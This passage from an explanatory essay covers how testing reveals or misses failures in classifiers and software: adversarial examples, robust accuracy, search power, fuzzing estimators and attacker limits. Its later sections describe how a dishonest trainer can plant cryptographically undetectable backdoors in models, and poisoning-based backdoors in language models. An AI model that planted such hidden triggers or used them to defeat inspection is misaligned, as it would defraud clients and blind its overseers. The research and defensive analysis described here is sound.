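from the boundary. For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, d is about 0.23. (It is only a coincidence that the spheres gave the same number.)

In three dimensions, this noise would have a typical length of 0.17, which is less than d. But each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 3,072 color values, so the typical length is 5.54. If 1% of random changes of length 5.54 cause an error, a chosen change of length 0.23 will also cause one. The chosen change can be 24 times shorter because it goes straight toward the boundary, while random noise is almost entirely in other directions.

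Neural networks aren't linear, so Ford and colleagues checked the prediction on several networks trained on CIFAR-10 or on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. For each picture, they found the noise level that produced 1% errors, then used a gradient search to look for the nearest error. Most of the distances were close to the linear prediction. For example, a network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of one panda picture as "miniature poodle". By the formula, the nearest such error should have been at a distance of 0.25, and a search aimed at that class found one at 0.19. A search that accepted any wrong class found an error at 0.024, so the error rate for one wrong class may be of little use for judging the others.

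The *Gaussian isoperimetric inequality*, the counterpart of the cap theorem for Gaussian noise, limits how far a typical noisy copy can be from an error, without any assumption about the boundary. Among all sets that a noisy copy has probability μ of landing in, half-spaces (everything on one side of a flat boundary) are the farthest from a typical copy. So for any classifier that misclassifies a noisy copy with probability μ below one half, at least half of the noisy copies are within σΦ⁻¹(1 − μ) of an error. The five networks that Ford and colleagues compared with this limit were already close to it.

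These results give average-case evidence some value against an adversary, but again mostly for showing that errors are close. A tester who measures a 1% error rate on noisy copies of a picture can prove that most of the copies have an error nearby, and can estimate how far the original picture is from one. Showing that errors are far away is much harder. According to Ford and colleagues, even with strong noise (σ = 0.6), the error rate has to be below 10⁻¹⁵ before the predicted distance exceeds 5. Establishing a rate that low would take more than 10¹⁵ noisy copies.

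In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about noise. For each of the 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, they trained a network to tell the two classes apart and found the small change needed to fool it on each picture. Then they tried 2,000 random changes at each of several sizes, up to ten times the size of the adversarial change. Even the largest rarely caused an error. They call this the "paradox of apparent stability" and conclude that random noise is an inefficient way to detect adversarial examples.

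The linear formula explains both results. If noise is ten times as long as the distance to the boundary, the share of noisy copies that cross it is 1 − Φ(√n/10), where Φ turns a number of standard deviations back into a probability. With 3,072 color values, this is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, so 2,000 attempts would almost never produce an error. Ford and colleagues saw errors 1% of the time because their noise was about 24 times as long as the distance to the boundary. For a picture with 150,528 values, a common size for ImageNet, the noise would have to be about 167 times as long to produce the same error rate. A noise test may therefore find no errors only because the noise was too weak.

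Noise can also make a classifier look more vulnerable than it is. Ford and colleagues tested a network that Madry and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The network seems to have learned to treat each pixel as either black or white, which cancels out small changes. It was more robust to such changes than an ordinary network, but less accurate in strong Gaussian noise (78% compared with 97%) and when a random fifth of the pixels was corrupted (28% compared with 81%). Its decision boundary is far from flat, so the linear formula doesn't apply.

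### Measurements on real pictures

The sphere and the Gaussian distribution share a property called *concentration of measure*: any set with a noticeable share of the probability is close to almost every point. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, proved that whenever the inputs have this property, small changes can make any classifier with a noticeable failure rate fail on most inputs. Lists of n independent items also have this property, so an adversary can make such a classifier fail on most lists by changing on the order of √n items. They left open whether natural images are concentrated in this way.

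Gilmer and colleagues had already found a reason to doubt that results for a sphere apply to real images. Points on a sphere vary equally in every direction, but handwritten digits vary far more in some directions than in others. The researchers looked for sets of MNIST pictures that could in principle be a classifier's errors. One half-space, with its boundary across the direction in which the digits vary most, contained 1% of the pictures, and the average distance from a picture to it was 6.59. A real network with a failure rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away. Another half-space, with its boundary across a direction of little variation, contained just 0.01% of the pictures, but the average distance to it was 0.084. A classifier that failed only in the second half-space would have a failure rate 100 times lower than one that failed only in the first, but its failures would be almost 80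 times closer.

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, turned this into a general method. For a given failure rate and a given limit on changes, they searched for the error set that an adversary could reach from the fewest pictures. On CIFAR-10, they allowed each color value to change by up to 8/255, or about 3% of its range, which is the usual limit in tests of robustness. They found an error set that contained 14.2% of the pictures and could be reached from 29.2%, counting those already in the set. The best robust network at the time, also by Madry and colleagues, failed on 12.7% of the pictures without an attack and on 53.0% under attack. On MNIST, the gap between the set and the network was much smaller. An adversary could reach the set from 8.3% of the pictures, and the network failed under attack on 10.7%. Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded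 that concentration was not the only reason for the weakness of existing classifiers.

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) showed in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* that the earlier search had missed better sets. They considered only half-spaces, which are much easier to search. They first tested their method on artificial Gaussian data, for which they could calculate the smallest possible share of inputs from which an adversary could reach the set. That share was 84.13%, and they got 84.18%, whereas every set found by the earlier method could be reached from any input. On CIFAR-10, they found a half-space that contained 5.22% of the pictures and that an adversary could reach from only 6.28% of them.

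*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes an ordinary network that happens to have exactly the same failure rate. It classifies 94.78% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, but gets none of them right when an attacker may change each color value by up to 8/255.

| CIFAR-10 error set | Share of pictures in the set | Share from which an adversary can reach it |
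|---|---|---|
| Half-space found by Prescott and colleagues | 5.22% | 6.28% |
| Errors of the ordinary network | 5.22% | 100% |

A tester who drew pictures at random would get the same failure rate in both cases. The failure rate meaningfully limited how far away the errors could be on the spheres, but on CIFAR-10 it is consistent with almost any distance.

These measurements undermine the argument that ordinary test errors make adversarial examples unavoidable. They don't affect Ford and colleagues' use of the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, because the noise they added was Gaussian regardless of how the original pictures were distributed.

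The measurements also do not show that anyone can build a classifier as robust as the half-space would allow. Prescott and colleagues construct theirs in theory by assigning the correct answer everywhere outside the half-space and a wrong one inside it, which requires knowing all the correct answers. They note that such a classifier may or may not be learnable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes problems for which a robust classifier exists and the data are sufficient to identify it, but no efficient algorithm of a broad type can find it. According to the same work, the sphere result probably does not fully explain adversarial examples in practice.

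Mathematicians have proved that adversarial examples are unavoidable under some assumptions about the data and avoidable under others. According to *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), even a perfect classifier has adversarial examples if the inputs are spread widely enough through a high-dimensional cube. Since a perfect classifier is never wrong, this must mean that a small change to the input alters its answer. If each class instead occupies a small enough part of the space, adversarial examples are avoidable. The half-space measurements suggest that standard image collections are closer to this second case.

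### Other explanations

If concentration doesn't force errors to be close, the cause must lie in the networks or their training. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks are too linear. A linear classifier multiplies each of an image's n color values by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker changes every value slightly in whichever direction does the most harm, the effects add up to a total proportional to n. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, so their total grows only as √n. With 3,072 values and equal weights, the attacker's change has about 55 times the effect of a typical random one.

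This explains why the direction of a change matters so much, and Goodfellow and colleagues also use it to explain why the same adversarial example often fools several different networks. The measurements in noise support this explanation, since most errors were about where a linear model would have them. But adversarial examples don't require linearity. The quadratic network on the spheres had plenty of them, even though its boundary is an ellipsoid.

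*A Boundary Tilting Persepective* attributes the problem to a boundary that tilts so that it lies close to the data. Such a tilt hardly reduces accuracy if it is in directions where the data vary little. The MNIST half-space at a distance of 0.084 is an extreme case, since it would cause one error in 10,000 pictures but lie very close to almost all the others. Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that networks rely on features that help to predict the class but that tiny changes can reverse. Relying on these features can make a network both accurate on random test pictures and easy to attack.

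Salvatore and colleagues offer a newer explanation. For each class, say "cat", they consider all the inputs that a network assigns to it with more than 90% confidence, including meaningless patterns. To sample this region, they started with random noise and altered it until the network was confident it was a cat. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the samples varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions. Real pictures of a class vary in only about 10 or 20, depending on the method. They argue that if the cat region extends through nearly every dimension, any picture of a dog must be close to it.

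They found the pattern in other networks too. In CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, the region for a string of gibberish had as many dimensions as the region for "a photo of a bedroom". Across 18 networks, those whose regions had fewer dimensions were more robust. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks will remain vulnerable until their regions have about as few dimensions as real pictures do.

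The correlation is good evidence that the two properties go together, but it doesn't show which one causes the other. Random noise already varies in all 3,072 dimensions. If a network needs only a tiny change to classify noise as a cat, the altered samples will vary in nearly as many. A high dimension may therefore be another sign of the weakness instead of its cause. The theoretical model also predicts larger distances than those observed. As a region goes from low-dimensional to full-dimensional, the model's average squared distance from a random input to the region drops from about 500 to about 50. That is still a distance of about 7, while an attacker who can change each value by 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 picture by at most 1.74.

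Several of these causes probably operate together. Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) reviewed 77 papers on how training data affect robustness in *It Is All About Data*. They found that a robust classifier needs more training examples than one that is merely accurate, and that the number rises with the dimension of the data. This fits the quadratic network, which had a tiny failure rate with a million training points but needed many more to remove the adversarial examples. Wrong labels and classes that lie close together also make networks less robust. Xiong and colleagues caution that most of the mathematical results rely on simple artificial data, and that most of the experiments use only images.

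### Image classifiers in 2026

The usual measure of progress is *robust accuracy*, the share of test pictures that a classifier still gets right after an attacker has tried to change them within the permitted limit. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, the network by Madry and colleagues scored about 47% in 2018. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists a 2023 network by Wang and colleagues at 70.69%. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) listed that network as fifth on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, where a network by Bartoldson and colleagues ranked first. CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, is harder. Among the robust networks that *VanillaBench* (2026) compares, scores range from 27% to 64% on CIFAR-10 and from 16% to 54% on CIFAR-100.

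More than a decade of work has helped, but an attacker can still defeat even a leading network on more than a quarter of these small pictures. Salvatore and colleagues write that neural networks are still far less robust than human vision. Concentration can't explain the shortfall, because the half-space that Prescott and colleagues found would allow a robust accuracy of almost 94%.

Making a network robust also lowers its ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the robust networks in *VanillaBench* classify 82% to 94% of unaltered pictures correctly, while its ordinary reference network gets 99.44% right. The gap remains when networks of the same design are compared. On the spheres, errors became more distant as they became rarer, but here the networks that resist attack fail at least ten times as often on unaltered pictures as the reference network. Anyone who chose between them by testing random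 pictures would therefore choose the reference network, which had no training against attacks.

Ford and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 network trained against attacks did better than an ordinary one on images with random noise. Such training tends to reduce accuracy on clean images, however, so a random test can favor either network, depending on whether the tester adds noise.

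## What an unsuccessful search for failures shows

A picture counts toward a classifier's robust accuracy if an attacker searched for small changes to it that would cause an error and found none. Testers can search any system for failures as an adversary would, instead of relying on random inputs to reveal them. Finding a failure proves that the system can fail, but if they find none, there may be no failure within an adversary's reach or the search may have missed one.

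How far an empty result should change their minds depends on the *search power*, the probability that the search would find a failure if one existed. Call the search power s, and let π be the probability, before the search, that a reachable failure exists. If there is one, the search misses it with probability 1 − s. If there is none, the search always comes back empty. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a failure exists after an empty search is

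π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)].

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a system has a certain kind of failure, then searches for one and finds nothing. If the search had a 90% chance of finding such a failure if it existed, the tester's estimate should drop to about 9%. If the search had only a 10% chance, the estimate should drop only to about 47%, so the search was hardly worth running.

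| Search power | Probability of a failure after an empty search, starting from 50% | The same, starting from 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 98% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 91% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 50% |

The last column is for the kind of program that nearly always has some reachable flaw. If a search with a power of 0.9 finds nothing in such a program, it is far more likely that the search missed a flaw than that the program has none.

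Random testing is also a search for failures, but usually a very weak one. If the 64-bit program from the first section has a failure, a billion random tests have only about a 5 × 10⁻¹¹ chance of finding it. Someone who thought a failure was 50% likely before the tests should therefore still think it almost exactly 50% likely after they all pass.

Testers seldom know s, and repeating the search doesn't necessarily help. If ten independent searches each have a 50% chance of finding a failure that exists, ten empty results reduce the probability of a failure from 50% to 0.1%. But the 50% may be an average. Suppose the tester thinks it equally likely that the method suits the system, giving each search a 90% chance, and that it doesn't, giving each a 10% chance. Ten empty results then leave a 15% probability of a failure, because they are also evidence that the method doesn't suit the system.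 If one failure in ten is of a kind the method can never find, the probability stays above 9% however often the tester repeats the search.

### Searches that were too weak

Testers can overestimate their ability to find failures, and research on image classifiers has a well-documented case. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses against adversarial examples, all from papers just accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. The inventors of each defense had attacked it and reported that it resisted an attacker with full access to the network. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the nine completely and one partly, within the limits the inventors had set for the attacker.

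The tests of all seven defenses had the same weakness. Standard attacks follow the network's gradient toward an error, and these defenses made the gradient useless without removing the errors. One of them, thermometer encoding, replaces each color value with a row of ones and zeros. On a ten-step scale, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in the color usually doesn't change the row, so the gradient gives an attacker no direction to follow. Athalye and colleagues ran the network normally but calculated the gradient as if the encoding were a smooth ramp. This approximation was good enough to find errors.

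Other defenses made random changes to each picture before classifying it, so the gradient was different every time. The inventors of one such defense had called an attack that accounted for many random changes "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues attacked it by averaging the gradient over a sample of the changes, and the classifier's accuracy fell to zero.

| Defense | Accuracy under the inventors' attack | Accuracy under the adapted attack | Greatest possible power of the inventors' attack |
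|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, with training on adversarial examples | 80% | 30% | 29% |
| Image quilting and similar transformations | Over 60% | 0% | Under 40% |
| PixelDefend, which moves each picture toward more typical ones | 46% | 9% | 59% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% | 67% |

The last column treats each picture as a separate search. With thermometer encoding, the inventors' attack produced errors on 20% of the pictures and the adapted attack on 70%. The inventors' attack therefore found at most two sevenths of the failures that existed, and possibly a smaller share, since the adapted attack may have missed some too. Of the pictures that survived the inventors' attack, at least five in eight had a failure within the permitted distance.

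The encoding also made the network worse, since Madry and colleagues' network kept 47% accuracy without it. The thermometer network had trained against the weaker attack and had not learned to resist the stronger one.

The inventors' own results contained a warning. Pictures designed to fool a different network reduced the thermometer network's accuracy to 67%, although the attack with full access had reduced it only to 80%. An attacker with full access can do everything an outsider can, so the full-access search must have been weak. Athalye and colleagues list four other signs of a weak search:

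- An attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many.
- Random sampling finds errors where the gradient search finds none.
- A larger permitted change doesn't make the attack more successful.
- The attack sometimes fails even when it may change the picture without limit.

The last of these is especially useful because the tester knows in advance what result a working search should give. Someone who can change a picture of a dog without limit can turn it into a picture of a truck, so a failure certainly exists and the search should always find one.

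Researchers then began to treat a defense that showed none of the five signs as properly tested. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that the signs don't cover every case, so a defense can pass the checklist and still rely on a useless gradient. Although the checklist can expose a weak search, passing it doesn't prove that the search was strong.

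Athalye and colleagues recommend an *adaptive attack*, which the tester designs after the defense is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. If the defense later changes, the attack has to change too. This matters because a defense that stops old attackers can still fail against new ones, as KataGo's defenses did.

Trying several attacks, and counting a picture as robust only if it survives all of them, gives a more accurate estimate than any single attack. If one attack succeeds on half of the pictures and a second attack succeeds on the other half, testing with either one alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, but the true figure is zero. Even the best robust accuracies on public leaderboards are upper limits, because an attack that nobody has tried could lower them.

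### Planting faults to measure search power

A tester can estimate a search's power by planting faults in a copy of the system and counting how many the search finds. If it finds 18 of 20, its estimated power is 0.9, but with so few faults the true figure could be as low as 0.72 at 95% confidence. At that power, a tester who started with a 50% probability that a real failure exists would still put it at 22% after the search found none.

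Even a search that finds every planted fault may miss others. The planted faults are a random sample, so the 3/n rule applies to them. Finding all 20 shows that the search misses less than about 14% of such faults. Showing that it misses less than 1% would take about 300 planted faults with no misses. This is still far fewer tests than measuring a tiny failure rate requires, because the tester doesn't have to wait for rare inputs to come up by chance.

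Planting faults in a program measures how well a search finds them. The result applies to real failures only if they are about as hard to find as the planted ones. If someone had tested a fuzzer on FFmpeg by planting faults that crash the program whenever a certain line runs, the fuzzer might have found them all, yet it would have kept missing the real flaw that appears only in a frame with 65,536 slices. Testers can plant more varied faults, but they can't draw them at random from all the failures that programmers might overlook.

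### The chance of a new discovery

Testers can also learn from how often a search still finds something new. In *STADS* (2018), Marcel Böhme compared fuzzing to the work of an ecologist who catches insects and counts species. A "species" in a program can be any feature the tester can recognize, such as a distinct crash or a line of code that an input reaches, and one input may belong to several species. The *discovery probability* is the probability that the next input belongs to a species nobody has seen yet, and Böhme uses it as a measure of the risk that remains when the fuzzer stops.

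This probability concerns species that the tester has never observed, but the ones observed exactly once provide an estimate of it. Suppose species i turns up with probability pᵢ in each input. After n inputs, the expected probability of the unseen species is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ.

The expected number of species seen exactly once, divided by n, is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹.

The two sums are almost the same. The tester can therefore estimate the chance that the next input reveals a new species by dividing the number of species seen once by n. This is the Good–Turing estimator. If a fuzzer has generated a million files and ten lines of code have each run for only one file, the estimated chance that the next file reaches a new line is about 1 in 100,000. The chance that another 10,000 files from the same fuzzer would reach one is at most about 10%. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that testers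 can extrapolate further in this way and use the same methods to estimate how many planted faults a set of tests would eventually find.

The second sum is slightly larger than the first, so the estimate is slightly too high on average. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) recommends it to software companies as a cautious figure for the chance that a user will encounter an undiscovered bug. In one of its examples, a program has 20 bugs that users encounter equally often. After 100 encounters, all 20 bugs have appeared in about 89% of cases, and the estimate averages about 0.6%.

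The estimate is cautious when averaged over many programs, but it can be ten times too low for a particular program. In the 11% of cases where at least one bug is still unseen, the true chance that the next encounter reveals a new bug is at least 5%. The estimate in those cases averages only about 0.5%, because one missing bug has almost no effect on how many of the others have appeared exactly once. According to *NOVA* (2026), the standard guarantees allow an error of roughly 1/√n. After a million inputs, that is about 0.001, or a hundred times the estimate of 1 in 100,000 in the fuzzing example.

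Two other limits matter more against an adversary. *NOVA* notes that the estimator applies only to further samples from the same source. An attacker who reads the code isn't sampling from the fuzzer, and may reach a new line on the first attempt. The estimate also covers only failures that would show up as a new species. Automated tests ran FFmpeg's faulty line repeatedly, so a tester who counted lines as species would have recorded it as already seen and assigned it no remaining risk.

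Researchers are still studying how well such estimates work for fuzzers in practice. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes a way to evaluate estimates of how much of a program a fuzzer can ever reach, because testers use them to decide when to stop.

When failures are a matter of degree, near misses are informative too. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (Baez and Diamond, 2025) studies a kind of fuzzing that runs a program on similar inputs and looks for the largest difference in its behavior. Baez and Diamond used it to look for information leaks in Java libraries, such as a running time that depends on a secret. They then used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a series, to estimate the risk that a longer search would find a larger difference. This method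 wouldn't work for the 64-bit program, which produces no near misses to extrapolate from.

### Measuring the attacker's effort

In 1993, Littlewood and several colleagues suggested measuring security by the effort an attacker spends before the next breach, much as engineers measure reliability by the time before the next failure. Effort can include money, skill and equipment as well as time. The measure is appealing after a search that finds no failures because the tester knows how much effort the search took, but an attacker with a better method may need much less to find one.

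Mayo and Armstrong worked out a case in which the defender's effort does translate into a figure for the attacker's. They assume that an attacker who knows nothing about where the faults lie can do no better than try simple inputs before complicated ones. An input is simple if a short program can generate it, as with a string of 64 ones. Defenders sort the inputs into tiers, where tier k contains everything that a program of k bits can generate. If they have tried R of the 2ᵏ programs in a tier and F of them produced faults, the estimated fault rate of the tier is

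[(2ᵏ − R)/2ᵏ] × [(F + 1)/(R + 2)] + F/2ᵏ.

The first term covers the programs the defenders haven't tried, and the second covers those they have. The defenders always test next in the tier with the highest estimate, because an attacker who knew their results would start there.

In a small tier, defenders can test every program. Tier 10 has only 1,024 programs, and if none of them produces a fault, the estimate falls to exactly zero. This is like ruling out the weakest passwords. In tier 64, a million tests without a fault reduce the estimate only to about one in a million, which would mean an attacker needs about a million attempts per fault. Defenders who rely on sampling can therefore show that an attacker needs roughly as much effort as they have spent, but only if the attacker has no better way to search.

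### What a tester can certify with chosen queries

Sometimes a few well-chosen inputs are certain to reveal any failure, so a tester doesn't have to settle for estimating search power. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) studies when this is possible. The tester in the paper can draw random inputs and query an unknown classifier on any input, but can't look inside it. About 1/ε² random inputs, each queried once, are enough to estimate the classifier's ordinary error rate to within ε.

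The robust error rate is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong or that an adversary could push across its decision boundary. Random inputs alone aren't enough to measure it. If real inputs fall on just a few widely separated points, a random sample of any size contains only those points and doesn't show how the classifier labels inputs between them. The tester also has to choose additional inputs near each sampled one.

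Suppose the inputs are points in a plane, and the tester knows the classifier divides the plane with a single straight line. An adversary can move a point anywhere within a diamond around it. Any line that crosses the diamond separates at least one corner from the center, so the tester needs to check the classifier's output only at the center and the four corners. About 740 sampled points, with five checks each for a total of 3,700, are enough to estimate the robust error rate within five percentage points at 95% confidence.

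If the adversary can instead move a point anywhere within a circle, no fixed number of questions is enough. A line can cut a thin sliver off the circle or just miss it, and the tester's questions may get the same answers in both cases. A fixed number is enough if the tester accepts a small margin. For example, if it doesn't matter how the tester treats lines that miss the circle but cut a concentric one 1% larger, 23 points evenly spaced on the larger circle are enough. A margin of 0.01% takes 223 points.

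Ashtiani and colleagues call such a collection of points a *witness set*. The classifier's answers at these points determine whether the adversary can succeed near a given input, so a search that asks about all of them has a power of exactly 1. But this works only because the tester knows what kind of classifier to expect. A classifier that gives one answer at a single unknown point and the opposite answer everywhere else has no finite witness set, and a margin doesn't help. As with the 64-bit program, the exceptional point could be one the tester hasn't asked about, either near the given input or far from it, and here there are infinitely many possible inputs.

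They also proved a connection between finding failures and learning to avoid them. If a perfectly robust classifier exists, the classifiers satisfy a technical condition, and an attacker can find every available failure with a few questions per input, then robust training needs little more data than ordinary training. So if the first two conditions hold but robust training needs far more data, some failures must take many questions to find, even for an attacker who is free to choose the questions.

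### When every feasible search fails

In the extreme case, failures exist but no feasible search can find them. The password checker from the first section is an example if it stores only a hash of a random 128-bit password. A search with 10¹⁸ guesses has a power of about 3 × 10⁻²¹, so failing to find a valid password is practically no evidence that none exists.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to hide such a failure in a classifier. In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The bank can check the program's accuracy on random applications, but a dishonest company could still build in a *backdoor*, a hidden rule that lets anyone with a secret key get any application approved by altering it slightly. The company could then sell this service to applicants, perhaps changing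 only the last digits of the amount they ask for.

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simple version of the backdoor. The company divides the input values into n groups and chooses a secret string of n bits. Each bit specifies whether its group must contain an odd or even number of non-negative values, and the backdoor opens when every group matches. Any given input meets this condition with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and they suggest an n of about 2,048, so random testing has almost no chance of finding an input that opens the backdoor. Someone who knows the secret can make any input open it by changing the signs of at most n values. However, an expert who reads the network can find the secret bits in it.

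The full version uses a *digital signature*, which involves two keys. The holder of the secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. The network treats part of each input as a message and part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the network outputs the answer specified in the message, and otherwise it behaves normally. The network contains only the public key, so even an expert who reads every weight can't find an input on which the backdoored network differs from the original.

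This result assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Signatures and most other modern cryptography depend on the same assumption. The result also applies only to searchers with realistic computing power, since anyone who could try every possible signature would find a valid one.

An expert who reads the signature version might notice that it contains a signature checker. A second construction removes that clue, but only for certain simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers. The company hides a periodic pattern in those numbers and otherwise trains the network honestly on the bank's data. Distinguishing the altered numbers from truly random ones is as hard as certain problems about high-dimensional lattices, which also underlie much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. If those problems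 are hard, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored network from an honest one, even with access to all the weights and training data.

Any efficient test has practically the same chance of passing the network whether or not it has a backdoor, so by Bayes' rule, a pass should barely change the tester's estimate of the probability that it has one. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a consequence for robustness. Suppose a training method always produced perfectly robust classifiers, and a backdoor of this kind existed for it. A dishonest trainer could then produce a classifier with an adversarial example close to every input, and no efficient test could distinguish it from a robust one.

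A search can sometimes find failures in a network even when its backdoor is undetectable. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that in the lattice-based construction, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. A search of that network could therefore succeed without revealing that anyone had tampered with it. In the signature construction, however, finding a planted failure would require forging a signature.

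### Who knows the trigger

The password checker shows why a failure that no feasible search can find may still matter. Suppose a programmer generates a random 128-bit master password, stores its hash in a bank's software and destroys the password. The software now has an input that opens every account, but no one will ever enter it. If the programmer instead keeps a copy, they can open every account. The code, the failure rate and the result of every feasible search are the same in both cases.

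Bogdanov and colleagues found a natural version of this in deep networks that take whole-number inputs and first compress them with a fixed table of random numbers. Every such network has pairs of quite different inputs that produce almost the same output. Such a pair could, for example, make a system accept a false match. Assuming that certain lattice problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can find pairs of this quality, so they are harmless in practice in an honestly trained network.

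A dishonest trainer can find pairs of inputs with nearly the same output by working backward. Before drawing the table, the trainer first picks a random list z of plus and minus ones, then draws a random table that almost cancels z out, so that adding z to any input hardly changes the output. If the table compresses n numbers to m, the trainer's advantage over everyone else grows roughly as 2^(n/m). Even with unlimited computing power, a tester trying to tell the tampered table from an ordinary random one would do only about √(m/n) better than guessing, ignoring logarithmic factors. The honest and tampered networks have the same kind of failures, but someone knows how to use those in the tampered one.

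Outsiders may learn a trigger by watching others use it. In Goldwasser and colleagues' lattice-based construction, the company activates the backdoor by adding the key to an input, so anyone who sees the input before and after can subtract to recover the key and use it on any other input. In the signature version, an observer can resubmit an altered input that already worked but can't learn from it how to alter a new one.

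Backdoors that enter a model only through its training examples offer less protection to the attacker. The attacker adds examples whose labels follow a secret rule, and the model learns the rule. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved that a defender can also learn any rule that a model can learn this way. With full access to the model and as many labeled examples as the attacker used, the defender can repeat the attacker's training. Experiments on four language models agreed with the proof. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the secret rule was easy, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

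This doesn't give testers a powerful search, because the defender must start with examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor. Kaneko notes that access to the model doesn't provide these examples and that an attacker can make such inputs rare. An investigation after an attack may find them, but by then the first search has already missed them.

When searching can't settle whether a backdoor exists, evidence about how the system was made still can. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a client could demand a mathematical proof that the trainer ran the agreed procedure on the agreed data. The client would also have to supply the random numbers or verify their source, since tampering with those alone is enough. This works when the client knows exactly what procedure to ask for and is only buying computing power. It is much harder when the client is also paying for the trainer's expertise.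 (Some methods instead neutralize a backdoor without finding it, by correcting the system's answers as it runs.)

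## When limits on the attacker make sampled failure rates informative

A defender who can't rule out failures in a system can still draw conclusions about attacks from a failure rate measured on random inputs, if they know that attackers are limited in certain ways. Attackers may have to choose inputs much as ordinary users do, may only be able to guess, or may rarely attack. Evidence for these limits must come from outside the tests.

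### Inputs at most R times likelier

Suppose that testers draw inputs from a distribution D and the attacker draws them from a distribution Q. The *density ratio* of an input x is Q(x)/D(x), the number of times likelier it is in an attack than in testing. If this ratio is at most R for every input, then

Q(F) = Σ Q(x) ≤ Σ R·D(x) = R·D(F),

where both sums run over the failure set F. Each attempt therefore causes a failure with at most R times the tested failure rate.

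After a million clean tests, the 3/n rule puts the failure rate below 3 × 10⁻⁶. If R is 1,000, an attempt has at most a 0.3% chance of success, and the chance that at least one of a thousand independent attempts succeeds could be as high as 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. In general, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is at most about 3RN/n. With R still at 1,000, keeping that bound below 1% for a thousand attempts would take about 300 million clean tests.

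R measures how much the attacker knows. An attacker who learns a fact true of half the test inputs and submits only those inputs has an R of 2. Ten such independent facts give an R of 1,024. For the 64-bit program in the first section, 64 such facts, one for each bit, identify the bad value and give an R of 2⁶⁴. The bound on the attacker's chance then rises to 1, which is correct but gives no information.

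R can be calculated for some kinds of search. An attacker who draws B random inputs and submits the most promising one can't make any input more than B times likelier, so R is at most B. Uesato and colleagues used this kind of search to find falls by their humanoid agent, and the rate of falls per episode rose about 3,300-fold. A tester who had assumed an R of 1,000 would have set it too low by more than a factor of three.

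Many attackers, such as the man with the altered bank card, have no finite R because they can submit inputs that never occur in the tests. An attacker can also exceed the limit by finding a failing input x and sending it every time, which makes x 1/D(x) times as likely as it was in testing. The limit therefore has to hold even after the attacker's first success.

The bound is more useful for changes in ordinary use than for attacks. If no input is more than ten times as likely among a new group of customers as it was in the tests, their failure rate is at most ten times the measured rate.

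### Attackers who can only guess

Paddy, the attacker in Anderson's example, tests at random, so R is 1 if the testers draw their inputs from the same distribution. Mayo and Armstrong give a reason why a real attacker with limited computing power might do little better than Paddy. They define a *description* of an input as a program that generates it. Fewer than 2⁵⁵ programs are shorter than 55 bits, so fewer than one 64-bit input in 512 has a description at least ten bits shorter than itself. The other inputs have hardly any pattern, so an attacker without outside information about which of them fail has no reason to try one before another.

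Simple inputs, such as a string of 64 ones, are the exception. Mayo and Armstrong suspect that faults are more common among them, because faults often come from unusual "corner cases". Attackers would try these inputs early, but a tester who draws strings uniformly would almost never reach them. Mayo and Armstrong therefore have defenders test each complexity tier from the previous section separately.

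One term in the formula for a tier's estimated fault rate is the share of the tier's programs already known to cause faults. Repairing those faults reduces that term but doesn't change the estimate for the untried programs.

Repairs make a large difference in a small tier. If defenders test all 1,024 programs in tier 10 and repair every fault, the estimate is zero no matter how many faults they found. If they run a million tests in tier 64 and repair the one fault they find, the estimate is still about two in a million. That is twice the estimate if they had found no faults, because one fault suggests others.

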